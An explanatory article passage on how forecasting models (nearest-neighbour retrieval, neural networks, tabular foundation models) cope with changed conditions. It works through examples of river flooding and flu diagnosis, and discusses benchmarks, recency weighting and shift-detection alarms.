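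More data from the old range cannot settle how a process continues outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) notes that infinitely many processes match on any finite training range but differ outside it. For example, the sine curve and a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. A forecaster has to choose between them using other knowledge, such as that the process repeats. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) suggests combining networks with symbolic models, which search for an explicit formula. That would help where a simple law governs the outcome, but a formula found inside the old range can also fail outside it.

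### When the same conditions lead to a different outcome

After the town dredges its river, a storm of 85 mm raises the water by 30 cm instead of 70 or 80 cm. Suppose the record holds several earlier storms of 84 to 86 mm that all raised the river by about 70 cm. A forecast of 70 cm from these nearest neighbours looks very reliable, because it shows neither of the usual signs of a poor local forecast, distant neighbours and conflicting outcomes.

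A network trained on the same record makes the same error. Zhang and Gilpin's copying algorithm also makes this error once a series stops following the rule that produced its context.

If storms arrive as often and bring as much rain as before, the inputs alone contain no sign that their relation to the outcome has changed. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed an alarm that warns when a model's new inputs are likely to cause errors, so they put such changes outside its scope.

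#### Does a fitted model have to start again?

Kritzman, who helped develop relevance-based prediction, sees such breaks as a reason to prefer methods that use past cases directly. Kritzman told Vereckey that if something unprecedented occurs, a fitted model is no longer good and "you have to start all over again".

When the change happens, however, a local model has only cases from before it. Its advantage comes afterwards, because it can use the first storm after the change in its next forecast without any training.

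But the old storms are still there and outvote the new ones. Suppose the record has 100 old storms of about 85 mm, which raised the river by 70 cm on average, and such storms now raise it by 30 cm. After m new storms of that size, the share of new storms among the neighbours is m/(100 + m) on average, so the average forecast is

$$70-40\,\frac{m}{100+m}$$

The forecast is still 66 cm after ten new storms and falls to 50 cm after 100. A neural network retrained on old and new storms would make much the same forecast, because it would average over the same mixture. The weight given to the old cases matters most, and a modeller has to choose it for either kind of model.

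A fitted model may not need to be refitted from scratch either. Suppose dredging cuts every rise by 60%, and the first few storms afterwards are all light. Someone with a global formula can detect the reduction by comparing its forecasts with the new outcomes, then multiply every forecast by 0.4. In the original example of six storms, the global line's forecast for 85 mm would drop from 72 to 29 cm. A local model with k = 2 would add the light storms to its store, but its nearest neighbours for 85 mm would still be the old storms of 80 and 100 mm, so it would still forecast 80 cm.

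Applying the same correction to the local model's stored outcomes requires a global assumption, that the dredging affected light and heavy storms alike. If it did not, for instance because heavy storms overflow the new channel, correcting the heavy-storm forecasts from light storms could make them less accurate. Kritzman is right that adding cases is easy, but a local model adapts only near the new cases. A global correction can spread from a few cases to all conditions, including those where it does not apply.

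### When some outcomes become more frequent

Suppose a clinic uses patients' symptoms to estimate the chance of flu. In the past, 10% of patients had flu. A certain combination of symptoms occurred in 60% of flu patients and 10% of the others. Among past patients with those symptoms, the share with flu was

$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.1}=40\%$$

Suppose 40% of past patients with certain symptoms had flu. For a new patient with those symptoms, a local model with many close neighbours gives a probability of 40%, and a majority vote predicts no flu. During an epidemic, 40% of all patients have flu, and the same symptoms now indicate it in 80% of cases. The neighbours are from before the epidemic, so the majority vote still predicts no flu and is wrong for four out of five patients with these symptoms. Using more of these neighbours only makes the estimate of the outdated 40%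 more precise.

If each illness still produces the same symptoms, the clinic can correct the votes by multiplying each neighbour's vote by the new frequency of its category divided by the old frequency. A neighbour with flu has a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and any other neighbour has a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If four of ten neighbours had flu, the weighted vote is 16 to 4, which gives the correct 80%.

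A neural network trained on the old patients also estimates 40% if its probabilities are accurate, and a similar correction works on its output:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Here p is the probability of flu for this patient, and π is the share of all patients who have flu. Neither kind of model has an advantage if the clinic knows the new share. The clinic often won't know it for a rare outcome, because estimating a new rate takes many new cases. If a complication affected one patient in 1,000 and now affects one in 500, the next 500 patients will include only one example on average.

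### Tests on later data

Researchers have tested retrieval under real changes over time mainly on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column an input. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight industrial data sets for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, delivery times and house prices. Models learned from earlier rows and predicted later ones.

Two of the models, TabR and ModernNCA, are partly local. They use a trained network to turn each row into a list of numbers, then predict from stored rows with similar lists. Both had done very well on older benchmarks, most of which split rows at random and so mixed earlier and later cases. In the table, a lower rank is better.

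| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks with a special encoding of numbers | 2.4 |
| XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees | 2.9 |
| Plain neural network | 5.0 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 |
| TabR | 6.0 |

Retrieval brought no overall benefit, although the differences from the plain network were small compared with the variation between data sets. TabR's error was 12% higher than the plain network's on house prices but 5% lower on temperature forecasts, where only one method did better.

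Rubachev and colleagues suggest two explanations. Gradual change may make old rows less useful for predicting new ones. The data sets also have a median of 261 inputs, many of them noisy or closely related to one another, which could lead to a poor choice of neighbours even if nothing changed over time. The ranks do not distinguish between these explanations.

Cai and Ye tested one part of the first explanation. Developers commonly train a model on the oldest rows and hold back the most recent ones to decide when to stop training. A retrieval model's stored cases then end well before the period it has to predict. When Cai and Ye moved the training rows up to the start of that period and kept the test the same, performance improved by an average of 1.62% across three models, and by 2.19% for ModernNCA, the only one of the three that used retrieval.

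This supports the idea that recent cases matter more to a retrieval model, but not by much. Cai and Ye then combined recent training rows with a better choice of rows to hold back, and compared 11 models. ModernNCA improved by 2.49% and TabR by 2.20%, close to the average of 2.18%, while a plain neural network improved by 3.50%. ModernNCA then ranked well ahead of the plain network, but TabR remained slightly behind it. So the weakness in *TabReD* came partly from how the researchers divided the data, and it does not apply equally to all retrieval models.

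#### Networks that read the stored rows

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, take the stored rows as input along with the query, so they use past cases at prediction time as a local model does. Like Chronos, they are pretrained networks and need no further training for a new data set. Their pretraining determines how they use the past cases.

*Beyond IID* (2026) compares three foundation models with eight conventional models on 142 data sets. The foundation models trailed the best conventional ones on data split by date. But 57% of those data sets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and the foundation models were generally weak on large data sets. The effect of splitting by date was no longer statistically significant after controlling for size. On data sets with up to 100,000 rows, the foundation models were competitive on later data.

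Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, one of the models they tested. The technical report on a later version, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), finds the same pattern. Carefully tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still did best overall on data split by date, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on datasets with at most 100,000 rows. These comparisons did not include TabR or ModernNCA, but they show that models that use stored rows at prediction time can still perform well when conditions change gradually.

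None of these benchmarks measures accuracy separately for rare events or sudden breaks. A difference of a few per cent in average accuracy on delivery times is weak evidence of which model would better predict a flood after a river has changed course.

### Giving recent cases more weight

The most direct remedy for a changed relation is to let old cases fade. A common rule halves a case's weight after a fixed period, the half-life h:

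$$w=2^{-\text{age}/h}$$

Suppose the town measures age by counting storms of about 85 mm and sets the half-life to ten storms. After ten new storms, the old ones hold half of the total weight, and the forecast is 50 cm instead of 66. After 20, it is 40 cm. But weights that fade at this rate average out noise only as well as 29 equally weighted storms, so with 110 storms on record the variance is nearly four times as high as with equal weights.

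Giving older cases less weight conflicts with the need to keep rare ones. If storms of this size come every two years and a case's weight halves every year, each storm has four times the weight of the one before it. The forecast then rests on the equivalent of 1.7 equally weighted storms, however long the record is. Measuring a case's age by the number of similar storms since then avoids this, but ten new storms take 20 years to arrive, so outdated cases lose weight slowly. Reducing weight with age works well for conditions that recur often, such as weekday traffic, but badly for the rare events that make stored cases useful.

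It is better to use the date of the break if someone knows it. The town could give less weight to storms before the dredging and full weight to later ones, although it would have few cases to use in the first years afterwards.

Cai and Ye gave the model the date as an input, represented by its position in the daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles, with an optional long-term trend. This improved a plain network by 1.31% but ModernNCA by only 0.30%. Entering the date as a single number slightly worsened both. Cycles help because the record contains earlier Mondays and winters, but it contains no earlier counterpart to a date after a permanent break.

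### Matching on changes instead of levels

Another remedy is to find a past case in which conditions were changing in the same way, and add the change that followed to the present value. Suppose the last two afternoons reached 35 and 37 °C. In an earlier warm spell, the temperature rose from 33 to 35 °C and then to 38 °C, the highest on record. Both spells include a rise of 2 degrees, and the earlier one was followed by a rise of 3 degrees, so the forecast is 37 + 3 = 40 °C. As with DynaBase, the forecast can exceed every outcome on record.

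Copying past changes works when the level drifts but the typical size of changes stays the same. It assumes that a rise of 3 degrees is as likely from 37 °C as from 35 °C. It does not help when something alters the size of the changes. After a river is dredged, for example, the same rainfall raises the water level less, so copying a rise from before the dredging gives a forecast that is too high.

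Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, argue that numerical similarity is often not enough to find useful cases in series whose behaviour changes over time. Their system, SERAF, searches for past cases in two ways. One search uses correlation, as RAFT does, which ignores differences in level between stretches of data. The other compares short descriptions that a program writes for each stretch, such as "Season: Winter; Main trend: upward; Main volatility: high". SERAF averages what followed the best matches from each search, then combines the two averages with the forecast of a simple trained network, giving the retrieved cases a weight that varies from query to query.

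The table shows the mean squared error on three of the seven data sets. CycleNet models repeating cycles explicitly and uses no retrieval.

| Data | SERAF | RAFT | CycleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.419 | 0.449 | 0.403 |
| Weather | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.224 |
| Electricity use | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.157 |

SERAF's error was 7% lower than RAFT's on exchange rates, which have no stable level to return to, and at most 3% lower on the other six data sets. SERAF had the lowest error of all eight methods on electricity use and on four sets of transformer readings, but CycleNet did better on exchange rates and weather. A description such as "upward trend, high volatility" can match cases that differ in level, but it is vague enough to also match stretches with different causes. The tests average errors over whole data sets, so they do not measure how SERAF performs just after a break.

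The meaning of an input can also change. An income of 50,000 is worth less after a decade of inflation, so a borrower with that income today may not resemble one who earned it ten years ago. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) proposes a network that adjusts how it represents each input according to the date. A local model can do something similar by adjusting incomes for inflation, or ranking each borrower's income against others from the same year, before it looks for neighbours.

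### Distance as an alarm

A local model already computes the distance from a new case to its nearest stored cases, and an unusually large distance can serve as an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues compared this alarm with others on 14 data sets in which the test inputs differed from the stored ones. They used two tabular foundation models and measured distance between the models' internal representations of the rows. They ran each alarm on batches of 128 new rows and set its threshold to give false alarms on 5% of batches from unchanged data.

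In seven of the data sets, the change was harmful, meaning it lowered the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The distance alarm detected at least 95% of the changed batches in six of these, but only 10% in the seventh, a set of small photographs. In the other seven data sets, the change did little or no harm, but the alarm wrongly sounded for every batch in five of them, including a set of census data on which the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

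A large distance from past cases shows that the inputs are unfamiliar, but the forecast may still be right. A storm can differ from all earlier ones in a way that does not affect the river. Ignoring every forecast made far from past cases would discard many good ones, especially for rare events, whose nearest cases are usually far away even when nothing has changed.

Nguyen and colleagues' own alarm, CALD, tests the model's behaviour instead. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its earlier predictions on the new rows while still getting a set of known old rows right. On familiar data these goals conflict, because changing the answers for new rows also spoils those for similar old ones. If the network can do both easily, the new rows probably lie outside what it has learned, and CALD raises an alarm.

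The better of CALD's two versions detected at least 99% of changed batches in six of the seven harmful cases and 71% in the other. In four of the seven harmless cases, it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time. In two others, on bank marketing and hospital readmissions, it almost always gave a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no alarm based only on a model's internal features can identify harmful changes perfectly, because harm depends on whether the new rows fall where the model makes mistakes.

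To detect a change like the dredging, the town has to compare forecasts with outcomes. If forecasts are right on average and usually miss by about 10 cm, a miss of 40 cm after the first heavy storm is hard to overlook. A change of 5 cm takes about 16 storms to detect, because the average of 16 errors has a standard error of 2.5 cm, half the size of the change. With one such storm every two years, that would take 32 years.
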